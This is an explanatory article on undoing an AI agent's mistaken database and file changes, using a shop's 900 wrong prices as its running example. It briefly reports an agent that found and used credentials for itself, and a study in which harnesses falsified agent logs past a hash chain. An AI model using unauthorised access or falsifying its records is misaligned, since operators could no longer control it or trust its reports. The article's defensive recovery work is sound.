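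Comparing snapshots of a table avoids reading the log. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a system that can freeze a table, make a separate copy to work on, and list the rows in which two versions differ. If the shop froze its price table at 13:59 and compared it with the live one at 15:00, staff would get the 900 wrong prices with their old values. They would also get every legitimate price change from that hour, with nothing to distinguish those from the wrong prices. A price that changed twice would appear only with its first and last values.

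If the agent instead works on its own copy, which nobody else edits, the difference contains only the agent's changes, so this solves the attribution problem. Staff can review the changes before merging them into the live table. But the changes don't take effect until somebody approves them, and an agent that takes orders or reserves stock can't wait that long.

### Versioned and delayed deletion

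Versioned storage keeps the previous version whenever a program overwrites or deletes a file, as Dropbox's history did for Baude's lecture notes. Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour period, keeps deleted data but not overwritten data. Both are easy to adopt because the storage service implements them and the harness needs no changes.

Neither necessarily records which session made a change or which files belong together. If an agent renames a function across 30 files, the user must find the right version of each file to undo the change. An agent with sufficient permissions may also be able to delete old versions permanently.

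### Saved copies and rewritten ones

If nobody kept the old version, a model could try to write it again. Wang and Qi tested how well this works for undoing a change to the agent itself in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, published in October 2026. They studied a platform that automatically revises its agents' prompts, the standing instructions that govern their behavior. They compared restoring a saved copy of the old prompt with having a model write a replacement without seeing the old one.

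The agent attempted simulated airline customer-service tasks, each scored as passed or failed. Restoration fidelity is the share of tasks with the same result after the undo as before the change. An unchanged agent doesn't score 1 because its answers vary from run to run, so it was also run twice for comparison.

| Undo method | Tasks | Fidelity | Unchanged agent, run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copy of the old prompt | 20 test tasks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
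| Prompt rewritten by a model, three attempts | 30 training tasks | 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90 | 0.98 |

The saved copy restored the agent's behaviour as far as the test could measure. The rewritten prompts fell short by 0.16 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.27. The two methods ran on different sets of tasks, so each result is best compared with its own baseline. The three rewrites were so similar that they effectively test only one kind of rewrite. The platform's automatic check rejected all three, so none would have gone live.

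Unsurprisingly, the saved copy worked, since the restored prompt was identical to the old one. The more useful finding is that a capable model's reconstruction of the old prompt behaved measurably differently. Wang and Qi tested only prompts, so their results don't measure how often a model would correctly guess a lost price or address.

Saving the original is probably more important for data than for prompts. A reworded prompt might work as well as the old one, but a customer's address has to be correct, and a model can't deduce the correct address from the wrong one. The exception is data that a program can calculate from other records. If the agent corrupts an order's total but leaves its items, prices and discounts intact, the shop can recalculate the total.

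In the experiment, nobody else edited the prompt between the change and the undo, so restoring the saved copy overwrote no later work. In a busy database, someone may have changed the same record since, so having the old value in the before-image isn't enough to decide whether to restore it.

### Who writes the log, and where it lives

In most agent systems, the harness writes the log, and an operator may have no independent way to check it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building and running agents and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the log.

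A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later edits become visible. Dai and colleagues added a chain to the coding agent aider, then made aider's harness falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. It protects entries after the harness has written them, but it can't reveal that the harness wrote a false entry or left something out.

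Records can also lose content without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs in one of the study's test sets. For example, when the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This gap is harmless for an undo because the rejected calls changed nothing. But the records looked complete, and they would have looked just as complete if the missing calls had run.

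Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second log outside the harness and comparing the two. In one test, this exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In the shop, the database can keep the second log. The harness records the agent's session and calls, while the database records the old and new prices. If both include the same identifier for each call, staff can match them, and they should investigate any price change without a matching call.

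The log should also be stored where the agent can't change it. OpenDev, Hermes and Claude Code all keep their recovery data in the user's home folder. A coding agent usually runs with the user's permissions, so a careless shell command could delete both the project and its recovery data. It is safer to keep the log on a separate machine or in a separate account that accepts new entries from the harness and the database but gives the agent no access.

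An operator must also decide what happens when recording fails. OpenDev and Hermes let the agent continue if they can't save a log entry or a snapshot, which is convenient for a developer who also uses Git. Blocking the write makes more sense for customer records, because a change may be impossible to reverse without a saved copy of the earlier data.

### How long to keep it, and the cost to privacy

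The log has to be kept for longer than errors stay hidden. Where the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied showed whether users were aware of the harm, 83% noticed it at once and 10% later. Those users were mostly developers watching their own files, and people may take longer to notice a wrong value in a business database. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and removes projects that nobody has used for seven days. In the shop, that might not be long enough to catch a wrong price on a product that sells once a month.

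Storage is rarely a problem for small records. If each entry in the shop's log takes half a kilobyte, all 900 need about 450 kilobytes. Copies of large files take up far more space, so Hermes also limits its whole store to 500 megabytes.

The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy, since a before-image preserves exactly what somebody changed or removed. If an agent deletes a customer's address from the shop's records at her request, the log still contains it. Copies made for coding agents can hold passwords and other secrets. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stores its session records unencrypted, and that if a tool reads a file containing a credential, the credential ends up in the record. Users can shorten the retention period or run a command that deletes a project's records, including its saved file copies, but either step also reduces what they can later undo.

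Tracybot limits the exposure by keeping its full chain of snapshots on the developer's computer, because the chain may include abandoned experiments or files the developer never meant to share. When the developer commits work, Tracybot shares only the snapshots of committed files and deletes the original chain. Some participants in a survey by Albu and colleagues still worried that companies could use such records to monitor developers.

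Zhao advises keeping only the fields that an auditor needs to check a claim. That works less well for undo, which needs the old value itself, not just proof that it changed. Encryption offers a partial compromise. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that encrypts the sensitive contents of its log. When someone asks for their data to be erased, the operator removes the encrypted contents but leaves the entries in place, and the hash chain remains intact. If the shop handled before-images this way, it could erase the customer's old address and still show that the agent had changed her record, but staff could no longer restore the address from the log.

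## Stopping the agent and finding everything it affected

An operator who has saved the old values and recorded who changed what can list the agent's own changes quickly. Finding what other people and programs have done because of those changes takes longer, and these effects keep accumulating until somebody stops them from spreading.

### The first steps

When the shop's staff notice the wrong prices at 15:00, they should work in this order:

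1. Stop the agent, along with any helper agents, scheduled jobs and automatic retries it has started. The agent finished changing prices at 14:00:40, but it may also have scheduled a job to email the new prices to wholesale customers at 15:30. If the shop can afford it, staff should pause the checkout too.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, including any it found for itself, as the agent at PocketOS did. Otherwise a process that nobody knows about could keep working. If the agent shares a database account with the website, the website will also need a new password.
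3. Preserve the log by copying it somewhere the agent can't reach and switching off automatic deletion. Staff should also save a copy of the database as it stands, in case the repair goes wrong.
4. Establish where the error began, which may be earlier than the first wrong price. If the agent copied its prices from a supplier's file with misplaced decimal points, the error began with that file, and other programs may have used it.
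5. List the agent's direct changes, which here are the 900 prices that session 3107 wrote. Staff must check separately any call that was still running when they stopped the agent.
6. Trace the dependent effects, meaning whatever other people and programs did because of the wrong prices.

Tracing comes last because it can take hours, and the earlier steps keep the damage and the evidence from changing in the meantime. Staff can start correcting the prices without waiting for the trace, once they have the list and have checked it for later edits.

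### How seconds of activity leave hours of consequences

The wrong prices stay in the database after the agent stops, and the checkout program uses them for new orders. Suppose 12 of the 60 orders placed between 14:00 and 15:00 include one of the 900 products. For each of these, the checkout program charges a card at the wrong price and the mail program sends a confirmation with the wrong total.

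That is one affected order every five minutes. If that rate held day and night, the shop would have 288 affected orders after a day and 2,016 after a week, all from 40 seconds of the agent's activity.

### Tracing effects as a graph

Staff can find these effects by treating the log as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are actions and pieces of data. An edge runs from an action to any data it wrote, and from a piece of data to any action that later read it. The search runs forward from the bad action:

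1. Mark all the data that the bad action wrote.
2. Mark every action that read this data while it was wrong.
3. Mark all the data that those actions wrote.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the search finds nothing new.

In the shop, the search finds:

| Marked items | Number | Why the search marks them |
|---|---|---|
| Product prices | 900 | The agent wrote them |
| Orders, each with a card charge | 12 | The checkout program read a wrong price |
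| Confirmation emails | 12 | The mail program read an affected order |

An order for product 4417 at 13:50 isn't on the list, because the checkout program read the price before the agent changed it. An order at 14:20 for a product whose price was right isn't on the list either. It came after the error but doesn't depend on it.

Tracing requires a record of reads, which many logs lack. A log kept for reversing changes needs to show only what the agent wrote. The shop can find the affected orders without a record of reads, because each order stores the product and the price charged, so staff can search for the 900 products at their wrong prices. They can't do the same with a sales report that stores only a total.

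### Missing and coarse edges

Suppose another program sent the whole price list to a comparison website at 14:30, and no log shows that it read the prices. The search finds the 12 orders and 12 emails, then ends normally. The comparison website keeps showing the wrong prices, and staff get no warning, because a missing edge looks the same as no effect.

Coarse edges, by contrast, make the search mark too much. If the log records only which table a program read, all 60 orders depend on the price table, and the search wrongly marks 48 of them. Each order also updates the stock table, which the checkout program reads before accepting the next order, and the accounts and delivery programs read the orders. After a few steps the search has marked almost everything since 14:00, and reversing it all would be little better than a full restore.

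Staff can remove many of these false matches by recalculating what each of the 60 orders would have cost at the old prices. For 48 orders the total stays the same, so the error didn't affect what those customers paid.

### Re-running only the affected work

Researchers developed this combination of tracing and re-running to recover from computer break-ins, where an intruder's changes get mixed with legitimate work much as an agent's mistakes do. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a Linux system that periodically copied files and logged what each running program read and wrote.

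To start a repair, an administrator identified the action that began the intrusion. Retro restored earlier copies of the files that action had changed and replaced the action with one that did nothing. It then re-ran the legitimate actions that had depended on those files, and continued with whatever depended on their results.

Before re-running an action, Retro checked whether the data that action used had changed. In the paper's main example, an intruder, Eve, adds an account to a computer's password file, and a legitimate user, Alice, later logs in. The login program reads the file but uses only Alice's entry, which Eve didn't change, so Retro doesn't need to repeat the login. In a test with a real attack, such checks cut the number of programs, functions and files under repair from 724 to 7.

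Kim and colleagues report that an earlier system, Taser, lacked this check and could wrongly roll back hundreds or thousands of files. Taser could ignore some kinds of edge to avoid this, but then it missed parts of some attacks. Retro repaired all ten attacks in its tests. Six repairs needed no help from the user, two needed the user to confirm something, and two needed the user to redo some work by hand. In one of the last two, the attacker had replaced the login program, so every later login really did depend on the attack.

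Retro treated a database as a single file, which is too coarse for a business where one database holds everybody's records. Chandra, Kim and colleagues addressed this in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (2011) with Warp, a system for websites. Warp logged every web request and database query with its result, and kept old versions of every row. An add-on in each user's browser recorded what the user typed and clicked. Warp could restore single rows, and it tracked reads by groups of rows, such as those with the same page title. If it couldn't determine which groups a query had read, it assumed the query had read them all.

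The Warp test most like an agent's error involved an administrator's mistake rather than an attack on the software. The administrator of a wiki, a website that its users can edit, gave someone access to the wrong pages, and that person edited them. Warp re-ran 13 of 1,000 page visits and finished in 11 seconds, while the original activity had taken 177 seconds of computing time. With 50,000 visits, it re-ran 11 and took 42 seconds.

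Another test shows how late discovery slows repair. When an attack came near the end of the recorded activity, Warp re-ran 258 database queries in 18 seconds. When the same kind of attack came at the start, it re-ran 1,800 queries and took 67 seconds, because more of the later activity depended on data that the repair had changed. In two tests where almost every visit depended on the attack, the repair took about ten times as long as the original activity.

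Shared logins caused the same problem for Warp as they do with agents. If an attacker stole a user's password, Warp couldn't separate the attacker's actions from the user's unless the user identified the genuine browsers. *Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) addresses the more general problem of cancelling a past operation in a database or web application, whether to recover from an attack or to remove private data.

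### Effects in other companies' systems

In HYCU's example, which is a vendor's illustration and not a reported incident, the wrongly downgraded sales opportunity affects three systems. The opportunity is in Salesforce, which stores customer records, the forecast is in a separate planning system, and the staffing plan is in Jira, a project-management program. The sales team discovers the mistake an hour later.

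Even if each system logs its own changes perfectly, a search of the Salesforce log will stop at the opportunity unless something links that entry to the forecast.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) proposed a system called Aire, which supplied the missing links by giving an identifier to every request and response that passed between two web services. Both services stored the identifier. When one service repaired its data, it could send the other a message identifying which past request to cancel or replace. If the other service was offline, the message was held until it could be delivered. Each service could accept or reject a repair, since an attacker could otherwise use fake repair messages to change its data.

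The main test linked a login service, a question-and-answer forum and a code-sharing site. An administrator had left a dangerous setting on in the login service. An attacker used the setting to join the forum as somebody else and post a question containing code, which the forum copied to the code-sharing site. After the administrator cancelled the setting, the repair passed through all three services and removed the post and the code. The forum re-ran 105 of its 2,196 requests. The attacker had posted early, so everyone who listed the questions afterwards had read the post.

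The forum had also sent a daily summary email that included the attacker's question. Aire couldn't recall the email, so it sent the forum's administrator a version without the question.

Aire can pass a repair only to services that also run Aire. In HYCU's example, Salesforce, Jira and the planning system would all have to support the same repair messages. If one didn't, the search would stop there, and somebody would have to continue it by hand.

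### What the recording costs

The three systems slow down normal work all year for the sake of a repair that may never be needed:

| System | Work repaired or repeated in one test | Cost in normal use | Log size per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro | 7 programs, functions and files | 35–127% more running time | 4–150 GB |
| Warp | 13 of 1,000 page visits | 24–27% fewer page visits handled | 2–3.2 GB |
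| Aire | 105 of 2,196 requests | 19–30% more processor load | 8–12 GB |

Retro's overhead is highest under extreme workloads, such as repeatedly rebuilding the Linux kernel. It added 35% to the running time of a website for submitting conference papers, but almost nothing when it had a spare processor core to itself. Retro can't directly undo an action after deleting its records, so the log limits how far back a repair can reach. At Retro's heaviest recording rate, a two-terabyte disk holds about two weeks of records.

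All three were research prototypes, and the researchers designed many of the test attacks themselves. The overhead on current hardware may differ. A company that worries only about its agents could probably reduce the overhead by recording only reads of a few important tables, but the graph would then lack an edge for any read outside those tables.

### Tracing a false memory through an agent's work

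Many agents save notes, known as memories, for use in later sessions. If a note is wrong, the agent may base a plan on it, call a tool, give a wrong answer and save further notes that repeat the error. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, adapted dependency tracing to this problem. Their method, dependency-guided rollback repair, starts after somebody has identified the faulty notes. It has five stages:

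1. Build a graph from the harness's records, linking notes, claims, plans, tool calls, results and answers.
2. Follow the edges forward from each faulty note and mark everything that may depend on it.
3. Check whether each marked item also has support that the faulty note didn't influence, and keep it if so.
4. Delete the faulty notes, set aside unsupported notes derived from them, and choose which steps to repeat.
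5. Repeat only the steps that the final answer needs.

The shop's search had no equivalent of the third stage. An agent may have concluded that a customer wants a vegetarian meal from both a faulty note and a booking form. If the note is removed, the conclusion still holds because the booking form supports it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. It produced a correct answer in 85.3% of them. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what needed repair, was correct in 77.3% and used more model calls. But when the researchers asked the same question again with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the cases that the method had repaired went wrong again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Repeating nearly every step reduced this to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case instead of about six.

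The method's higher success rate doesn't come from finding more of the damage. It scored 0.57 for how accurately it picked out the affected claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model's judgement scored 0.95. The check for other support was also lenient, keeping 141 of the 143 derived notes it examined. One unaffected source was enough to keep a plan that set both a destination and a budget, even if that source supported only the destination.

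In a further 50 cases, most with several faulty notes, the method succeeded in 68%, compared with 54% for the next best method. All the figures come from single runs, and the researchers warn against reading them as estimates of performance in real use. The method depends on complete and accurate records, since it misses damage when an edge is missing and discards good work when an edge is false.

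Few other studies test this kind of repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on agents that update their own memories, tools or instructions, and finds little evidence on repairing what was derived from a bad entry. It notes that one successful attempt is enough to show that an attack is possible, but showing recovery requires checking every place where the damage could resurface. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery that accounts for dependencies as an open problem in the field.

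### Which of the agent's jobs to stop

An operator who stops every queued job may also discard useful work. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides which parts of an agent's task remain valid when a user revises an instruction while the agent is working. The same decision arises after an error.

REVISE records what each step of the task read. If the user changes the budget for a trip, any step that read the budget is affected, and so is any step that used an affected step's result. REVISE cancels affected steps that are running and doesn't start those still waiting. It repeats affected steps that had finished, if the task still needs them. Unaffected steps continue, and REVISE reuses their results after checking again that no later change has made them invalid.

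Where the records are incomplete, REVISE treats more of the work as affected. If it can't find a safe point to resume from, it restarts the whole task, as it did in all 48 test cases without detailed records. This wastes work, but it is safer than assuming a step is unaffected because no record links it to the mistake. The shop's staff should follow the same rule and stop any queued job unless the log shows that it didn't use the wrong prices.

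In almost 16,000 test runs, REVISE never released an outdated result. It used 41% to 56% fewer model calls than restarting the task. The benefit in practice may be smaller, because many changes affect most of what follows. When Qi and colleagues examined 20 real revisions from coding sessions, only six seemed to leave a separate branch of work untouched. The tests also cover only steps that the software itself runs and records.

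### People who acted on a wrong figure

Neither REVISE nor dependency-guided rollback repair can trace what a person did after reading a wrong figure. At 14:40 the shop's buyer sees that product 4417 is selling unusually fast and phones the supplier to order 200 more. Correcting the price doesn't cancel her order, and although the database may show that she opened the sales page, it has no record of the call or the reason for it.

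The same could happen in HYCU's example. A manager who sees the lower forecast might turn down a job applicant, and recalculating the forecast would not reverse that decision.

Retro couldn't undo what a user had already seen, but if the repair changed what the screen would have shown, it emailed the user the difference. The shop could do something similar by listing the staff who opened an affected price or sales page between 14:00 and 15:00, sending them the correct figures and asking what they did with the wrong ones. That list would omit anyone who heard a figure from a colleague or read it in a copied spreadsheet, so the shop should also tell all staff which products had wrong prices, and when.

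## Reversing the agent's changes without losing later work

A correct undo removes the agent's mistaken change and keeps everyone's later work. Restoring all the old values removes the mistake but may overwrite later work. To avoid that, the undo has to compare the old values with the current ones and leave unclear cases to a person.

### Why matching the starting state isn't enough

In controlled recovery experiments in November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi showed how an undo can delete later work. An agent's tool created a table in a SQLite database, a later user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with that row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that only compared the database before the agent's change and after the undo would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking separately that later changes have survived.

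Saving and restoring less data helps. In the trials in which a full snapshot always failed, *EvoUndo* also tested a snapshot of only the values that the unwanted change had touched. Restoring those values worked in all 300 trials in which the later change affected a different part of the system, but in only 159 of the 300 in which it affected another item in the same part, such as a new entry in the same list. Putting back a saved copy of a whole list presumably removes any entry added since. The shop's log should therefore hold only the old price, not a copy of the whole product record.

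### Inverse actions in reverse order

The simplest algorithm goes backwards through the agent's log and applies the opposite of each action:

```
for each change in the agent's session, newest first:
    if the agent created the item:     delete it
    if the agent deleted the item:     put the saved copy back
    if the agent overwrote a value:    write the before-image
```

An example in Oracle's database manual shows why the order of reversal matters. A faulty transaction (a group of changes that a database saves together or not at all) raises an employee's salary from 555 to 655, adds a finance department and deletes the employee. Oracle can list a command to reverse each change. If an administrator reverses the newest change first, the commands restore the employee with a salary of 655, delete the department and reset the salary to 555. If the administrator starts with the oldest change,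 the salary command has no effect because the employee's record is still missing, and the record is later restored with the salary at 655.

The commands may not work when run by hand, even in the right order. The salary command finds the employee's row by its physical address, and Oracle warns that a reinserted row may have a different address.

This algorithm does not account for anything that happened after the agent's changes, so it is safe only if nobody has touched the same items since. The main exception is a quantity that people add to and subtract from. Suppose an agent wrongly subtracts 10 from a stock count of 50, and customers then buy three of the product, which leaves 37. Writing back the before-image of 50 would leave out the three sales. Adding 10 to the current count gives the correct count of 47.

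The undo should stop and ask a person if it has no before-image for a change, or if it is about to delete something that others have since added to, such as the table in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment.

*Baseline* reverses a mistake by calculating its inverse, adjusting that inverse so that later writes take priority, and adding the result to the end of the history as a new change. It doesn't delete the mistake from the history because later operations may depend on it and collaborators already have copies of the old history. *Cassette-Editor* (2026), which describes a video editor shared by people and agents, takes a similar approach. To revert one earlier step, the agent reads the project as it stood before that step and writes a new edit that keeps the later steps.

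Having a model write the reversal is riskier than restoring saved values. In EvoUndo's trials, recovery programs written by a model worked in 243 of 300 cases when the later change was in a different part from the one being reversed, and in 131 of 300 when both were in the same part. They never succeeded where restoring the saved values failed. But EvoUndo's method is meant for changes that saved values can't reverse, and these trials didn't show how well it handles them.

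### Restoring a value only if the agent's value is still there

A conditional write checks for later work before it changes anything:

```
for each price the agent changed, in a single step:
    if the current price is still the agent's price:
        write the old price
    otherwise:
        leave it and add the product to the review list
```

In most databases, a single command can do this for one product. For product 4417, it sets the price to €24.99 only if the price is still €2.50, and the database reports how many rows changed. One means the old price is back, and zero means somebody has changed the price or deleted the product.

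The shop's staff run the undo at 15:20. Of the 900 prices, 870 still hold the agent's value, and the undo resets them to what they were before the agent's change. Staff have changed the other 30 since 14:00, so those go to review.

The review list should show the old price, the agent's price, the current price, and who made the last change. In 18 of the 30 cases, an employee had already typed the old price back in, and the reviewer only has to confirm it. In the other 12, all garden products, a colleague took 10% off at 14:45 for a sale without noticing that the prices were wrong. One had cost €40.00, the agent made it €4.00, and it now costs €3.60.

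The undo program must check that the agent's value is still there and write the old value in a single step. If it reads a price, finds the agent's value and writes the old price a moment later, a colleague may have saved a new price in between, and the program would overwrite it. Bartak gives the same warning about version checks, which protect later work only if the database does them during the write.

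If the agent changed a price twice, the undo should treat both changes as one. For example, if the agent cut the price from €24.99 to €2.50 and then to €0.25, the undo should check that the price is still €0.25 and then restore €24.99. It can do this only if the log shows that nobody else changed the price between the agent's two writes.

### When somebody has confirmed the agent's value

If a colleague had kept product 4417 at the agent's €2.50, a conditional write that compares only prices would restore the old price and end the clearance sale. If the undo also checked the version number, it would send that product to review. It would then restore 869 prices and leave 31 to staff.

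The version number wouldn't help if she had looked at the price, decided to keep it and told the sales team by email, because she would have saved nothing. The only protection is to show the list to the people responsible for the prices before the undo takes effect.

Version numbers also cause false alarms. The number goes up after any edit to the record, such as a spelling correction in the product's description, so the undo would send the product to review even if nobody had changed its price. A few unnecessary reviews are probably acceptable to avoid overwriting a colleague's decision, but there would be too many if staff edit the records constantly. The shop could avoid most of them by keeping a separate version number for each price.

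### Merging three versions

A three-way merge can repair a record or file that both the agent and somebody else have edited. It compares the before-image, the agent's version and the current version, one part at a time:

```
for each part of the record or file:
    if current version = agent's version:        use the before-image
    otherwise, if agent's version = before-image: keep the current version
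    otherwise, if current version = before-image: keep the current version
    otherwise:                                   ask a person
```

In a database the parts are usually fields, and in a text file they are lines or paragraphs. Suppose the agent had also changed the category and delivery time of a kettle:

| Field | Before-image | Agent's version | Current version | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
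| Price | €24.99 | €2.50 | €2.50 | €24.99 |
| Description | Steel ketle | Steel ketle | Steel kettle | Steel kettle |
| Category | Kitchen | Garden | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| Delivery | 3 days | 30 days | 5 days | A person decides |

The merge undoes the agent's price change, keeps a colleague's spelling correction and leaves the category alone because someone has already fixed it. Only the delivery time needs a decision, because it differs in all three versions.

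A merge can finish without a conflict and still produce nonsense. If a colleague saw the kettle at €2.50 and added "now under €3" to the description, the merge would restore the price to €24.99 and keep her sentence. The two edits are in different fields, so they don't conflict. A person should therefore read any merged record that customers will see. Many files, such as photographs, can't be merged this way because they have no separate parts to compare.

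### Re-running later steps

None of these methods gives the right price for the 12 garden products. The product that now costs €3.60 should cost €36.00, which is the old, correct price of €40.00 less the colleague's 10% discount. Her discount was legitimate, but she applied it to a wrong price.

Selective re-execution corrects the number and repeats her action:

```
reverse the agent's mistake
list the later steps that used what it changed
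while the list isn't empty, take the earliest step:
    if its inputs are the same as before:  keep its old result
    if it has an external effect:          stop and ask a person
    otherwise:                             run it again, and if the result

differs, list the steps that used it
```

For this to work, the log must record the action "take 10% off" and not just the resulting price. A person should still approve the new price, because the colleague might have chosen a different discount if she had seen the correct price.

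Retro, the Linux recovery system that repaired break-ins this way, needed the administrator's help with conflicts, such as when the intruder and a legitimate user had changed the same line of the password file. It also needed help with external actions it couldn't repeat. Kim and colleagues give the example of an intruder's program that had connected to a remote server. Retro paused there, and the administrator could tell it to continue without the connection. To limit the work, Retro stopped re-running a program once its state matched the original run again.

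The shop shouldn't re-run the 12 orders that customers placed at the wrong prices, because the checkout program would charge their cards again. Wang and colleagues note that repeating a tool call with external effects requires either a tool that can be reset or a compensating action.

Rerunning steps that a language model carried out is also a problem, because the model may give a different answer the second time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends separating these steps from the predictable ones. If step 17 of a run changes, the harness discards the results that depended on it, keeps the others and records the new run as a separate branch. Keeping an old answer whose inputs haven't changed saves a model call and avoids introducing a new error.

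### File experiments

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file from a saved copy, as Kiro's checkpoints do. The second restored it only if nobody had edited it since the agent, and the third was a three-way merge. They used four versions of the file, with plain or international characters and two kinds of line ending. Each result was the same in all four:

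| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old file restored | Old file restored | Old file restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left alone | Agent's edit reversed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

These are 36 of the study's 48 observations. In the other 12, the system couldn't save a copy of the file before the agent's edit, so it blocked the edit and there was nothing to undo.

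Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight trials that had one. Restoring only files with no later edit lost nothing, but it repaired just four of the 12 files. The merge repaired eight and left four for a person to resolve. It is therefore the best of the three for text, but only because it repaired files in which the later edit was in a different paragraph from the agent's change. How often that happens in real work depends on how people divide up their files.

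### Git and SQLite experiments

The same study tested six tools that agents use, three for Git and three for SQLite, in 16 scenarios. Each scenario used two texts, for a total of 32 observations, and a complete second run gave the same results. A Git commit is a saved version of the project. The undo for an agent's commit was a soft reset, which moves the project's history back by one commit without changing the files.

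| Agent's action | What happened next | Undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Nothing | Soft reset | Everything restored |
| Git commit during a merge | Nothing | Soft reset | Files restored, merge markers lost |
| Git commit | A colleague's commit | Soft reset | Colleague's commit removed, agent's kept |
| New SQLite table | A new row in the table | Delete the table | New row lost |
| Changed SQLite row | An edit to another row | Conditional write | Agent's change reversed, later edit kept |
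| Changed SQLite row | An edit to the same row | Conditional write | Later edit kept, agent's change left to a person |

The merge markers are small files in which Git records that the user is combining two lines of work. After the soft reset, the files and history looked right, but the markers were missing. Without them, Git would record the next commit as an ordinary one and lose the link to the second line of work. The test exposed an error in Waghmare and Sufi's registry of tools, which had listed the commit as fully restorable.

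When a colleague had committed after the agent, the soft reset removed the wrong commit. The colleague's file remained on disk, so the work wasn't lost, but the agent's mistake stayed in the project's history. A check on the latest commit prevented this by stopping the undo. Git's revert command is a better way to undo the mistake. It adds a new commit that reverses an earlier one, and it requires the user to have no uncommitted changes in the folder.

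The rollback command cancels only unfinished database transactions, so it could not undo the agent's change to a row in SQLite. The agent's tool had already made the change permanent by the time it returned. The conditional write worked only because the researchers had saved the old value in advance.

These experiments show that particular undo procedures can fail, but not how often they do. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test specific claims and ran them on small files and databases on one computer. They didn't test crashes or edits made during an undo.

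When a website handles many requests at once, it is hard to tell which request caused which change. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) identify this as a fundamental difficulty in *Ancora*, which describes a system that removes an attacker's changes from web applications.

### Oracle's Flashback Transaction

Databases offered selective undo long before AI agents existed. Oracle described a feature called Flashback Transaction in the manual for version 11g of its database, released in 2007. An administrator names one or more past transactions, and Oracle reverses them with new ones while the database stays open.

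Before it does so, Oracle looks for dependent transactions. According to its current manual, a later transaction depends on an earlier one in any of three cases:

- The later transaction changed a row that the earlier one had changed.
- The earlier transaction deleted a row, and the later one added a row with the same primary key, the value that identifies a row.
- The earlier transaction changed a value that rows in another table refer to, and the later one changed such a reference.

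Oracle's *DBMS_FLASHBACK* lists four ways to handle these dependencies. Suppose the shop's agent had changed all 900 prices in one transaction, and staff had changed 30 of them since:

| Option | What Oracle does | Result in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| NOCASCADE (the default) | Stops at the first dependent transaction and names it | No prices restored |
| CASCADE | Reverses the dependent transactions too | All 900 old prices back, the 30 staff changes lost |
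| NOCASCADE_FORCE | Ignores dependent transactions | Probably the same 900 prices |
| NONCONFLICT_ONLY | Reverses only the rows without a conflict | 870 old prices back, 30 left alone |

NONCONFLICT_ONLY restores the same prices as the shop's conditional write and leaves the same ones alone. It reverses only part of the agent's transaction, which suits the shop's prices but wouldn't suit a transfer between two accounts. CASCADE and NOCASCADE_FORCE would probably leave the same prices but differ in their effects on other data. For example, if an employee had corrected a price and added a new product in the same transaction, CASCADE would also remove the product.

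Oracle treats a later transaction as dependent if it changed the same rows or keys, but not if it only read them. The 12 orders at wrong prices wouldn't count as dependent, because the checkout program only read the prices. An operator who relied on Oracle's report alone would miss those orders.

The administrator must also prepare the database in advance. Database Journal's *Oracle Database 11g* lists the requirements, which include keeping archived logs and recording extra information about each change. Even then, Flashback Transaction can't reverse a transaction that changed the structure of a table, such as by removing a column. It also doesn't work on tables that hold large objects, such as images or very long texts.

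SQLite's session extension is a smaller tool for the same job. It records changes in a file called a changeset, which a program can invert to undo them. SQLite's *Constants Passed To The Conflict Handler* page lists the problems a program can meet when it applies a changeset, such as a row that is missing or no longer holds the expected values.

*Session extension*, the manual page of a Python library for SQLite, explains that the program can skip each conflicting change, apply it anyway or cancel the whole undo. It can also save the conflicts in a second changeset for later. The shop could produce its review list of 30 prices this way. A smaller format, the patchset, leaves out the old values, so it can't be inverted.

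### Totals, unique values and foreign keys

Each row may be correct after an undo while the database as a whole is not. Stored totals are a common example. Suppose a customer's order contains €30 of goods, and an agent wrongly removes a €10 item, reducing the stored total to €20. The customer then adds a €5 item, bringing the total to €25. The undo puts the €10 item back but leaves the total alone because it has changed since the agent's edit. The order now contains €35 of goods with a total of €25. The undo should recalculate such totals instead of restoring them.

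Many databases also require some values to be unique. In Oracle's example, somebody later gives the deleted employee's number, 111, to a new colleague. Restoring the deleted employee would create two people with the same number, so the database rejects the change. A program could give one of them a new number, but payroll or the building's door system may already use the old one, so a person should decide.

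A foreign key is a value in one table that must match a row in another, such as the supplier number stored with each product. Suppose an agent adds a supplier by mistake and staff then enter three real products under it. Depending on how the database is set up, deleting the supplier would either fail or delete the three products too. The undo should stop before deleting any row that later work refers to.

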